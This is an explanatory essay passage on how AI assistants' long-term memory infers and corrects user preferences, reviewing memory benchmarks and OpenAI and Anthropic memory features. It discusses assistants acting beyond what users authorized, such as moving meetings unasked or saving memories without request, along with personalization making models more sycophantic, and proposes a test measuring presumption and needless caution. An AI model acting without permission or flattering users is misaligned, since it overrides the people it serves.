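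Dana's rule about client meetings could go missing in the same way. A summary file prevents this because it is always in the model's input, but that also causes it to spread preferences from one context to another, and is probably why the profile in PRISK was so intrusive. A reasonable design would always show the model Dana's rules about how she wants to be helped, each labeled with the context in which she gave it, and let the model search for the rest of her history. Li and colleagues didn't test that combination.

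### Television characters as test users

The four users in MemPABench are based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. Transcripts of three seasons show how each character reacts to other people's help in many situations, which gives a more coherent personality than a random list of traits. Li and colleagues changed the names and places so that models couldn't rely on memorized information about the shows. Models guessed 53.2% of the settings correctly when told who the character was, but only 46.4%, which is close to chance, when given the disguised profile.

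The method has limits. Comedy writers give characters strong and predictable reactions, and Dana's are probably milder. The transcripts also contain little about some preferences, such as how often someone wants progress reports, and the researchers chose 25 of the 112 settings themselves.

The test also included only four users. The confidence interval for the summary file accounts for uncertainty about which settings were included, but it treats the users as fixed. Calculated from the published scores, the file's average gain was about 20 percentage points for one user, 9 or 10 for another and 4 or 5 for each of the other two. Slightly more than half of the overall benefit therefore comes from one user, and a different set of users could have produced a much larger or smaller figure.

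The simulated users' reactions are meant to reveal their preferences, which real people's reactions often don't. Two annotators checked a sample and agreed that 99.3% of the reactions revealed the preference. An assistant that can't learn from these users will probably do no better with Dana, who may just sigh and fix the calendar herself. The poor results for search are therefore more convincing than the gain from the summary file.

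### Synthetic and real conversations

Invented histories have a similar bias. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that synthetic dialogues are too uniform and state personal information too plainly. Its test uses 2,500 conversations of 6 to 249 turns from WildChat, a collection of exchanges between real people and chatbots.

Some models are much worse at finding implied information than stated information. When asked to extract personal information from the conversations, GPT-4.1-mini found 55% of what users had said directly and 0.3% of what they had only implied. DeepSeek-V3.2 found 54% and 47%. A synthetic test full of plain statements could make these two models look equally good. Dana's habits are almost all implied, since she has never explained what she means by "a bit much."

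Real conversations also contain things that test designers tend to leave out, such as role-play. If a middle-aged professional once pretended to be a student, an assistant writing their résumé shouldn't describe them as one. GPT-4.1-mini handled such cases correctly 26% of the time when it worked from the conversation itself, but only 14% to 22% of the time with the seven memory systems that Xiao and colleagues added to it. One system, EverMemOS, captured 93% of the personal information in the conversations, but only 5% of what it stored matched anything the annotators considered correct. Yet it raised the model's score for applying users' stated attributes from 41% to 72%. Which result matters more depends on whether forgotten or false facts are more likely to harm the user.

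AlpsBench uses real conversations, but a language model wrote the requests that test whether an assistant uses what it has learned. Annotators decided what each conversation revealed about the user, and nobody could ask the users what they meant. An annotator who reads "Thursday is a bit much" has to interpret it as a stranger would, so the method works for facts like a user's job but is much weaker for private meanings.

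Some evidence on sycophancy does come from human users. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that researchers from MIT and Penn State found that personalization features often make models more agreeable over long conversations. OP-Bench and PRISK therefore probably show the right direction of the effect, though perhaps not the right size.

### Models as judges

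Most of these tests use language models to grade answers, because human grading is slow and expensive. The usual defense is that the models agree with people. In AlpsBench, agreement between the judging model and human experts ranged from 73% for extracting information to 96% for retrieving it. The PRISK paper reports agreement of 84% to 90%, but for two of its three measures, annotators were shown the judging model's score and explanation and asked whether they were sound. People are more likely to accept a plausible explanation than to arrive at the same score on their own.

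Even a judge with 90% agreement can badly distort the rate of a rare error. Suppose an assistant over-personalizes 5% of its answers, and the judge catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. The reported rate is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14, nearly three times the true rate. If the same assistant never makes this error without memory, the judge will still report 10%. The difference between the two runs is 4 percentage points, close to the true difference of 5. Comparisons with a memory-free run are therefore more trustworthy than the rates themselves, provided the judge has the same error rates in both runs.

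The same model may also be used for several parts of an evaluation. In AlpsBench, DeepSeek-V3.2 drafted the correct answers for the extraction task, which people then checked, and later judged the results. It also took the test and came first in extraction, with a score of 67.4% to GPT-5.2's 67.2%. Even a slight bias in the answer key towards DeepSeek's way of describing people could account for a lead that small. In MemPABench, one Gemini model played the users, rated the assistant from their point of view and served as the outside judge of its behavior. The two sets of ratings were within one point of each other on 90% of the final tasks, but this agreement is weak support for either set because both came from the same model. Li and colleagues had a different model re-judge 418 cases as a check. Their main result doesn't depend on any of these ratings.

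### Silence isn't confirmation

Outside a laboratory, developers have to judge an assistant largely by how its users react, and most often they don't react at all. Li and colleagues list "a tolerated shortcut" among the ways people reveal a preference. But Dana may say nothing about a moved meeting because she didn't see the notice, had no time to object, or thought that making Priya reschedule again would be worse than keeping the new time. Li and colleagues also mention a study in which an agent contacted people twice a day and about a third of the conversations ended with the agent's last message unanswered. The people who didn't reply could have been content, irritated or away from their phones.

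Suppose the assistant moves a meeting on each of the 20 days when Dana writes "a bit much," and she wanted that on 16 of them. (These figures are illustrative too.) If she complains about half of the unwanted moves, the assistant receives two complaints and appears to be right 90% of the time instead of 80%. She is silent after every wanted move and half of the unwanted ones, so her silence doubles the odds that she wanted the move from 4:1 to 8:1, a probability of 0.89. A memory system that records each silence as "Dana confirmed" treats that probability as 1.

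The mistake grows if the system counts repeated silences as separate evidence. If Dana never reads the notices, her tenth silence adds no evidence beyond the first. Developers could get a less biased figure by picking a few actions at random and asking her about each one. This takes some of her attention, but it includes cases she would never have complained about. Asking soon after the action would also help, before she forgets what she wanted.

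A user's silence is even less useful for detecting presumption, because someone who wanted the meeting moved has little reason to complain that the assistant moved it without asking.

### A test for presumption

None of these tests measures whether an assistant presumes too much when it has read a request correctly. MemPABench comes closest, because one of its preferences is how much the assistant may do without approval. But it scores this preference like any other. An assistant that correctly infers from a user's reactions that she likes it to act alone gets full marks, although according to the argument from authority, such an inference doesn't give it permission. The test also doesn't separate out cases in which the assistant understood the request but should still have waited.

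A better test would keep the reading correct and vary only the permission. In every version, Dana writes "Thursday is a bit much," wants her one-to-one with Priya moved, and has a record that makes this equally probable. The versions differ in what she has allowed:

| What Dana has done before | If the assistant now moves the meeting unasked |
|---|---|
| Told it to move internal one-to-ones whenever she calls a day "a bit much" | Authorized |
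| Replied "perfect" each time it moved one and told her | Probably authorized |
| Approved a draft each time | Presumptuous |
| Never learned that it had moved any | Presumptuous |
| Told it to ask before moving anything | Forbidden |

The assistant may move the meeting, offer a draft, ask or do nothing. Its presumption rate is the share of the last three versions in which it moves the meeting. Its rate of needless caution is the share of the first two in which it doesn't. Reporting the second rate prevents an assistant from getting a perfect score by always asking. Suppose two assistants understand Dana equally well and both move the meeting in 90% of the authorized cases, but the first also moves it in 85% of the other cases and the second in 10%. A test of how accurately they understand her can't distinguish them. The first assistant is responding to how likely she is to want the move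 and almost ignoring what she has allowed. Running each model without memory would show how readily it acts by default.

People should provide the labels in the second column, preferably by judging changes to their own calendars. Participants could connect a real calendar while the assistant worked on a copy, so that no colleague received a notice. For each action, they would answer "Did you want this?" and "Was it all right to do it without asking?" Half of the participants should answer before learning how the change worked out, because a good outcome makes people more forgiving.

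People will disagree, especially about the second row, and the results should show how their answers split. RPEval and BenchPreS both dropped cases on which annotators couldn't agree, but this test should keep them because they show where permission is unclear and an assistant ought to ask. The second question may also suggest an objection that people wouldn't have raised themselves. A separate group could describe in their own words what they thought of each action, which would show how many mention permission without being prompted.

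## Correcting what the assistant has learned as the person changes

In her ninth month with the assistant, Dana describes three more days as "a bit much" and turns down the drafted change each time. She had wanted a move in 16 of 20 earlier cases, but the lesson the assistant drew from that record now looks doubtful. The right correction depends on whether the lesson was never true, applies to fewer situations than the assistant assumed, or has gone out of date.

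### False, too broad or out of date

| What is wrong | How it might have happened | Pattern of refusals | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lesson was never true | Tom typed most of the old remarks | Dana refuses as often as she always did | Delete the entry and anything the system inferred from it |
| It is too broad | Every past move was a work meeting, and the new remarks are about family evenings | All in one setting | Keep the entry and write its limits into it |
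| It is out of date | Tom now runs most of her internal meetings, so she has less reason to move them | All after a certain date | Stop using the entry, but keep it with its dates |

The wrong correction can introduce new errors. If the three refusals were about family evenings and the assistant counts them as evidence against the whole habit, its estimate for work meetings drops from 80% to 70%, although nothing at work has changed. Sorting memories by domain, discussed earlier, would help only if the system also sorted the refusals. Three cases are too few to show a pattern reliably, so the assistant should also check what the entry was based on.

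Entries often claim slightly more than the user said. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about real users. One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana," and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is probably true, but the user could have been making a playlist for a friend. A judging model compared each memory with the user's whole history and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some low-rated memories may have come from uploaded files, which the judging model couldn't see. Invented memories therefore seem uncommon, but an assistant's information about Dana's phrase is nearly all inferred.

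An assistant can keep relying on a false note despite evidence against it. In Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), Claude played Pokémon Red with a folder of notes that it could read and rewrite. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) reports that Claude noted that a building was east of a mountain it had to cross, when the building was to the west. Claude left the building, recorded the mountain as crossed, and soon fell down a one-way slope that put it back on its earlier route. It concluded that it had walked too far west, which explained the fall without casting doubt on the note. After falling three times, it turned back, and it never reached the next city.

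The researchers then had Claude review the same notes outside the task and check them against transcripts of earlier sessions, a process called "dreaming." Claude found the mistake and rewrote the note, and with the corrected note it reached the city. This single example doesn't show how often such reviews work, and the correction depended on a transcript that showed where the building was. A review of Dana's transcripts could reveal that an entry misquotes her, but not that she disliked a move she never complained about.

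### How quickly to discount old evidence

If the lesson was true but Dana has since changed, the assistant has to decide how fast to abandon it. The simplest rule is to keep adding new cases to the count. After 12 contrary cases in a row, her record is 16 of 32, or one half, so the estimate doesn't fall below one half until the 13th. At her usual rate of two or three such remarks a month, that takes about five months.

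A faster rule multiplies the weight of all the old evidence by 0.8 each time a new case arrives. After one contrary case, the 16 wanted moves count as 12.8 and the total is 20 × 0.8 + 1 = 17, which gives 75%. The two rules then diverge:

| Contrary cases in a row | Plain count | Old evidence multiplied by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 70% | 65% |
| 6 | 62% | 47% |
| 13 | 48% | 15% |

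Six cases are now enough to bring the estimate below one half. But by the earlier calculation, a draft was worth offering whenever the probability was above one sixth. With plain counting, Dana would have to turn down 77 drafts in a row, over about two and a half years, before the assistant stopped offering them. With discounting, it would stop after 13.

Learning faster also makes the estimate noisier. Under the discounting rule, the total weight of the evidence shrinks towards 5, the sum of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on. At that point, three contrary cases in a row lower an estimate from 80% to 41%. If Dana consistently wanted a move four times in five, the estimate would still typically be off by about 13 percentage points, however long she used the assistant. A plain count of 100 cases would typically be off by 4. A multiplier of 0.95 would give the evidence a total weight of 20 and a steadier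 estimate, but the assistant would be slower to notice a change. The best multiplier depends on how often Dana changes, which the assistant also has to guess.

Another approach is to watch for a sudden change. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that counts the cases for and against each entry. It archives an entry if the overall estimate falls below 0.3 or if the success rate in recent cases falls below 0.34. The overall estimate alone would be very slow to respond, since Dana's entry would survive 34 contrary cases, so the recent success rate would usually trigger the move. If the system looked only at the last three cases, two refusals would be enough to archive the entry. But even if Dana hadn't changed, there would be about a 10% chance of at least two refusals in any three drafts. The rule is better suited to a software tool whose correct setting has switched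 than to a person whose habit always had exceptions.

Zhou and colleagues also showed how harmful old entries can be. In a simulation where users' preferences reversed completely, a memory that kept every entry in use succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 84% for no memory. A version of their system that also tested new entries before using them reached 87%, but over the whole simulation it did no better than having no memory. Fixed programs made the choices in these tests, so the results don't show how a language model would handle the same entries.

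### Changes that nobody announces

TEPA recognizes a conflict only when two entries give different answers about the same thing. Suppose Dana mentions in passing that Tom now runs most of her internal meetings. This doesn't contradict anything in her record, but the reason for many of her past moves may no longer apply.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict. In their example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions having broken a leg. They built 400 such cases, buried them in long conversation histories, and asked three kinds of question about each. One asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. Another wrongly assumes it, by asking for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The last simply asks for a commuting plan for the week. The best system they tested handled 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often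 found the new information but failed to act on it, and they often accepted an outdated assumption in the question. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better. (The models in MemPABench, described earlier, also coped poorly with changed preferences.)

Some implicit conflicts are less clear than the answer key implies. In one example from Chao and colleagues, a user who has settled in Portland later finds that dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. They treat this as showing that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. The assistant should become less sure that the user lives there, and ask if the answer matters to the request. The broken leg is a different case because it has only interrupted the cycling habit. The user will probably resume cycling in a few months, and an assistant that had deleted the habit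 would have to learn it again.

An outdated entry can therefore still be worth keeping, as *PACMI* (2026) argues, because it may remain true as history. The paper adds that any memories that depend on the outdated one, such as restaurant suggestions based on where someone used to live, need checking too. That check is practical only if each entry records what it was based on. Some models already record this in their own notes. In another of Anthropic's experiments, Claude answered a series of database questions, learned the right answer after each and could write notes for later. 机器之心 reports that Sonnet 4.6 left scattered lists of untested guesses, while most of Opus 5's entries included a rule and the evidence that it was right.

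If the memory system keeps old entries, it has to mark them as old. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model correctly answered 19 of 100 questions about changing facts with no history, 37 with the full history, which contained both old and current versions, and 97 with only the current statement. The 97 is a ceiling, because the researchers used the answer key to pick the statement and also changed the prompt. In *MoM* (2026), simply labeling stored facts with the order in which they arrived raised accuracy on simple questions from 71% to 94% for one length of history.

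Keeping old entries also makes mistaken updates reversible. In a test from the same paper, a system replaced a correct fact with a wrong one and then learned that the new one was wrong, without anyone repeating the original. The system recovered the original every time if it had kept it and never if it had deleted it. If the assistant decides too quickly that Dana has changed, it can restore the archived entry.

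### When guesses return as evidence

All these rules assume that new cases show what Dana wants, but they stop showing it if the assistant always acts on its guess. Suppose it moves a meeting on each of the next 20 days she calls "a bit much," but she now wants that only half the time. As in the earlier example about silence, she complains about half of the unwanted moves, so the assistant records 15 successes and five failures. Adding these to the old record lowers the success rate only from 80% to 78% (31 of 40), so the assistant barely detects the change in what she wants.

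Discounting old evidence doesn't solve this, because the new evidence is biased too. The estimate would settle at around 75%. Even if Dana never wanted a meeting moved, the assistant would count half of its moves as successes.

The record also lacks evidence about the alternatives. If the assistant always moves Priya's one-to-one, it gathers more and more evidence for moving that meeting and none about whether Dana would rather have moved the budget review. If it becomes confident enough to clear crowded days before Dana writes anything, she has no reason to use the phrase, and the assistant's estimate of what the phrase means stops changing.

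A memory system can create a similar loop if it writes new entries after reading old ones. Dash and colleagues found that 70% of a typical memory's words appeared in the user's messages and earlier memories from the same conversation. The share rose to 84% when they included the user's whole history. They suggest that earlier memories may influence later ones. The evidence is weak, since a longer text will contain more of any memory's words by chance. But if earlier memories do influence later ones, "Dana likes light Thursdays" could appear in several entries that all come from one guess.

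The memory system can limit the damage by recording how each case came about. A move Dana explicitly asked for is good evidence of what she wants, a draft she approved is weaker evidence, and a move she said nothing about is weaker still. If the system derives an entry from these cases, it should not count that entry as another case.

### Occasional checks

The assistant needs evidence that its own guesses haven't shaped, so it has to let Dana choose now and then. For example, it could offer a draft or ask a question on one in five of the occasions when it would otherwise act. It should pick these occasions at random, because if it checks only when it is unsure, it will never discover the mistakes it is confident about.

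Where the assistant already offers drafts, as it should for the one-to-one, it gets most of this information without extra effort from Dana. But accepting a draft shows only that she finds the suggested change good enough. An occasional open question, such as "Which meeting should I move, if any?", would show what she would have picked herself. On the earlier scale, the burden on her is 1 instead of 0.5, so the assistant might ask it one time in five.

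Checking adds more expected loss where acting is the best choice, but not much more. For the private reminder, a wrong move has a loss of 2. If there is an 80% chance that Dana wants it moved, acting has an expected loss of 0.4 and a draft has a loss of 0.5, so each check adds 0.1. Checking four times in 20 remarks adds 0.4 over eight months. If Dana has changed and now wants the reminder moved only half the time, acting has an expected loss of 1, which is 0.5 more than a draft. An assistant that fails to notice the change adds a loss of 10 over the same period.

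Four checks are still too few to detect the change reliably. If Dana now wants a move half the time, there is a 69% chance that she will want one on two or fewer of the four checked occasions. If she hasn't changed, that chance is still 18%. The assistant should therefore check more often after a refusal, or when it learns of something like a new job, and less often when her answers have been steady. It should never move a different meeting just to see how she reacts, because that would also inconvenience Priya and other colleagues.

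### Repair in conversation

People usually correct a misunderstanding without waiting for a pattern of evidence to emerge. Repair is the exchange in which someone notices a misunderstanding and the parties put it right. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks distinguished starting a repair from completing it. A speaker may do both, as in "Move Tuesday's, I mean Thursday's, meeting." A hearer may start one by asking "Which meeting?" and leave the speaker to complete it.

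Speakers correct themselves far more often than others correct them. In "The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation", Schegloff and colleagues explained that the speaker gets the first chance to fix a problem, within the sentence or just after it, before anyone else has replied. Hearers also tend to hold back for a moment, and then usually point to the problem instead of supplying the correction. "Preference" in the title refers to this arrangement, not to what any speaker would like.

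If the assistant shows Dana a draft before moving a meeting, she can see how it has understood her and correct it before Priya hears anything. If it moves the meeting as soon as she finishes typing, she can only object afterwards. The assistant should then undo the move, tell her which remembered item led to it, and change that item. For example, it might write: "I've moved Priya's meeting back to Thursday and told her. I had moved it because when you've called a day a bit much, you've usually wanted something moved. Should I ask first in future, or ignore that phrase?"

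Undoing the action includes telling Priya, since restoring the calendar entry won't stop her from planning around Friday. When the assistant names the item, Dana knows what to correct. If she knows only that the assistant made a mistake, she can say "Don't do that," but the assistant has to guess whether she means this meeting, this phrase or acting without asking. Her answer also helps the assistant tell the causes apart. "That was Tom" means the item was false, "not for family things" narrows it, and "I used to" puts it in the past. If the assistant only apologizes and leaves the item unchanged, it will probably make the same mistake again.

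An explanation can do harm in sensitive cases. The widow whose assistant withdrew her from the choir needs her place back, but she may not want to read how often she has cancelled things. A brief apology and an offer to explain would be enough.

Suppose Dana replies, "I'm just venting when I say that. Don't move anything." If the assistant counted this as one more contrary case, her record would become 16 of 21, and its estimate would drop only from 80% to 76%. But she has told it what the phrase means and what not to do, so it should treat her reply as a standing instruction. The memory system should store the reply in her own words, with the date, separately from the counts, and exempt it from discounting.

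"Not this week," by contrast, is just another case, because it applies to one occasion. If the assistant can't tell which she means, it should ask. Dana can also make an exception without withdrawing the rule. If she later writes, "Thursday is a bit much, so please move something," the assistant should move something on that Thursday but continue to treat "Thursday is a bit much" by itself as venting. If she does this several times, the assistant can ask whether the rule still holds, but it shouldn't drop the rule on its own.

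### Who controls the record

A user can also correct the record directly if she can see it. Users had not asked for most of the memories that Dash and colleagues studied. The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mainly from the United States and Europe, who obtained their data under European data protection law and donated it. ChatGPT had saved memories about 65 of them. In 96% of cases, the message that led to the memory contained no trigger such as "remember," "save" or "note that."

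That figure probably overstates how often ChatGPT acted alone. Someone who wrote "From now on, keep your answers short" presumably wanted ChatGPT to remember it, but might not have used a trigger word. Still, the researchers detected requests from only 25 of the participants. By their count, 28% of the memories contained personal data as the law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, mostly about desires and goals.

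OpenAI has since changed the system. Its *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, explains that the saved memories of 2024 tended to go stale. ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue, and they stayed as written. Thurrott quotes OpenAI as saying they could also contradict one another. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process that learned from past chats, and the 2026 version of that process became the basis of the whole system. This version revises memories as time passes. After a trip, for example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

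According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's accuracy in OpenAI's own tests rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026 when the passage of time mattered. Its score for following users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, and its score for recalling facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%. OpenAI's examples are about trips, diets and equipment. The results may not carry over to habits of wording because, unlike a trip, a change in what someone means by "a bit much" has no end date.

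Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary is a high-level view that may leave out details, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT may also list the sources behind a personalized answer, such as a past chat or an email, but the list may not show everything that shaped the answer. If Dana's assistant worked this way, the summary might say that she prefers lighter days but omit the phrase that led to the move. She couldn't correct the missing entry in the summary, but she could still tell the assistant that it had misunderstood her.

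Removing a memory takes more work than correcting one. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a piece of information but doesn't delete its source. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and deleting the memory doesn't delete the chat. OpenAI tells users who want to remove something fully to delete it everywhere it appears, including the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. That is manageable for an address mentioned once, but Dana's habit is spread over 20 conversations, and if she missed some of them, a background process could presumably infer it again. An instruction such as "Don't draw conclusions from how I complain" would be more practical for her than finding every example.

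Background revision also creates a problem for standing instructions. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user called the change "really disruptive" because they had used saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer." One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does illustrate the difference between guesses and instructions. A system should update its guesses about Dana as she changes, but it should not reword her rule about client meetings. ChatGPT has a separate place for custom instructions, and some users can switch back to the older list of saved memories. Since August 2026, Claude users have been able to edit memories by topic, and sensitive topics are off by default, according to iClarified's *Anthropic Unifies Claude Memory Across Chat and Cowork* (2026).

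Researchers have worked less on how to discard memories than on how to collect them, according to a survey of 435 papers quoted in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026). Archiving old entries is the best technical design because it helps the assistant recover from mistaken updates, but Dana may want the record of her mother's treatment gone. The assistant should archive entries it decides are out of date, but when Dana asks it to delete an entry, it should also delete any archived copies and anything it inferred from that entry, even if it later has to learn something again.
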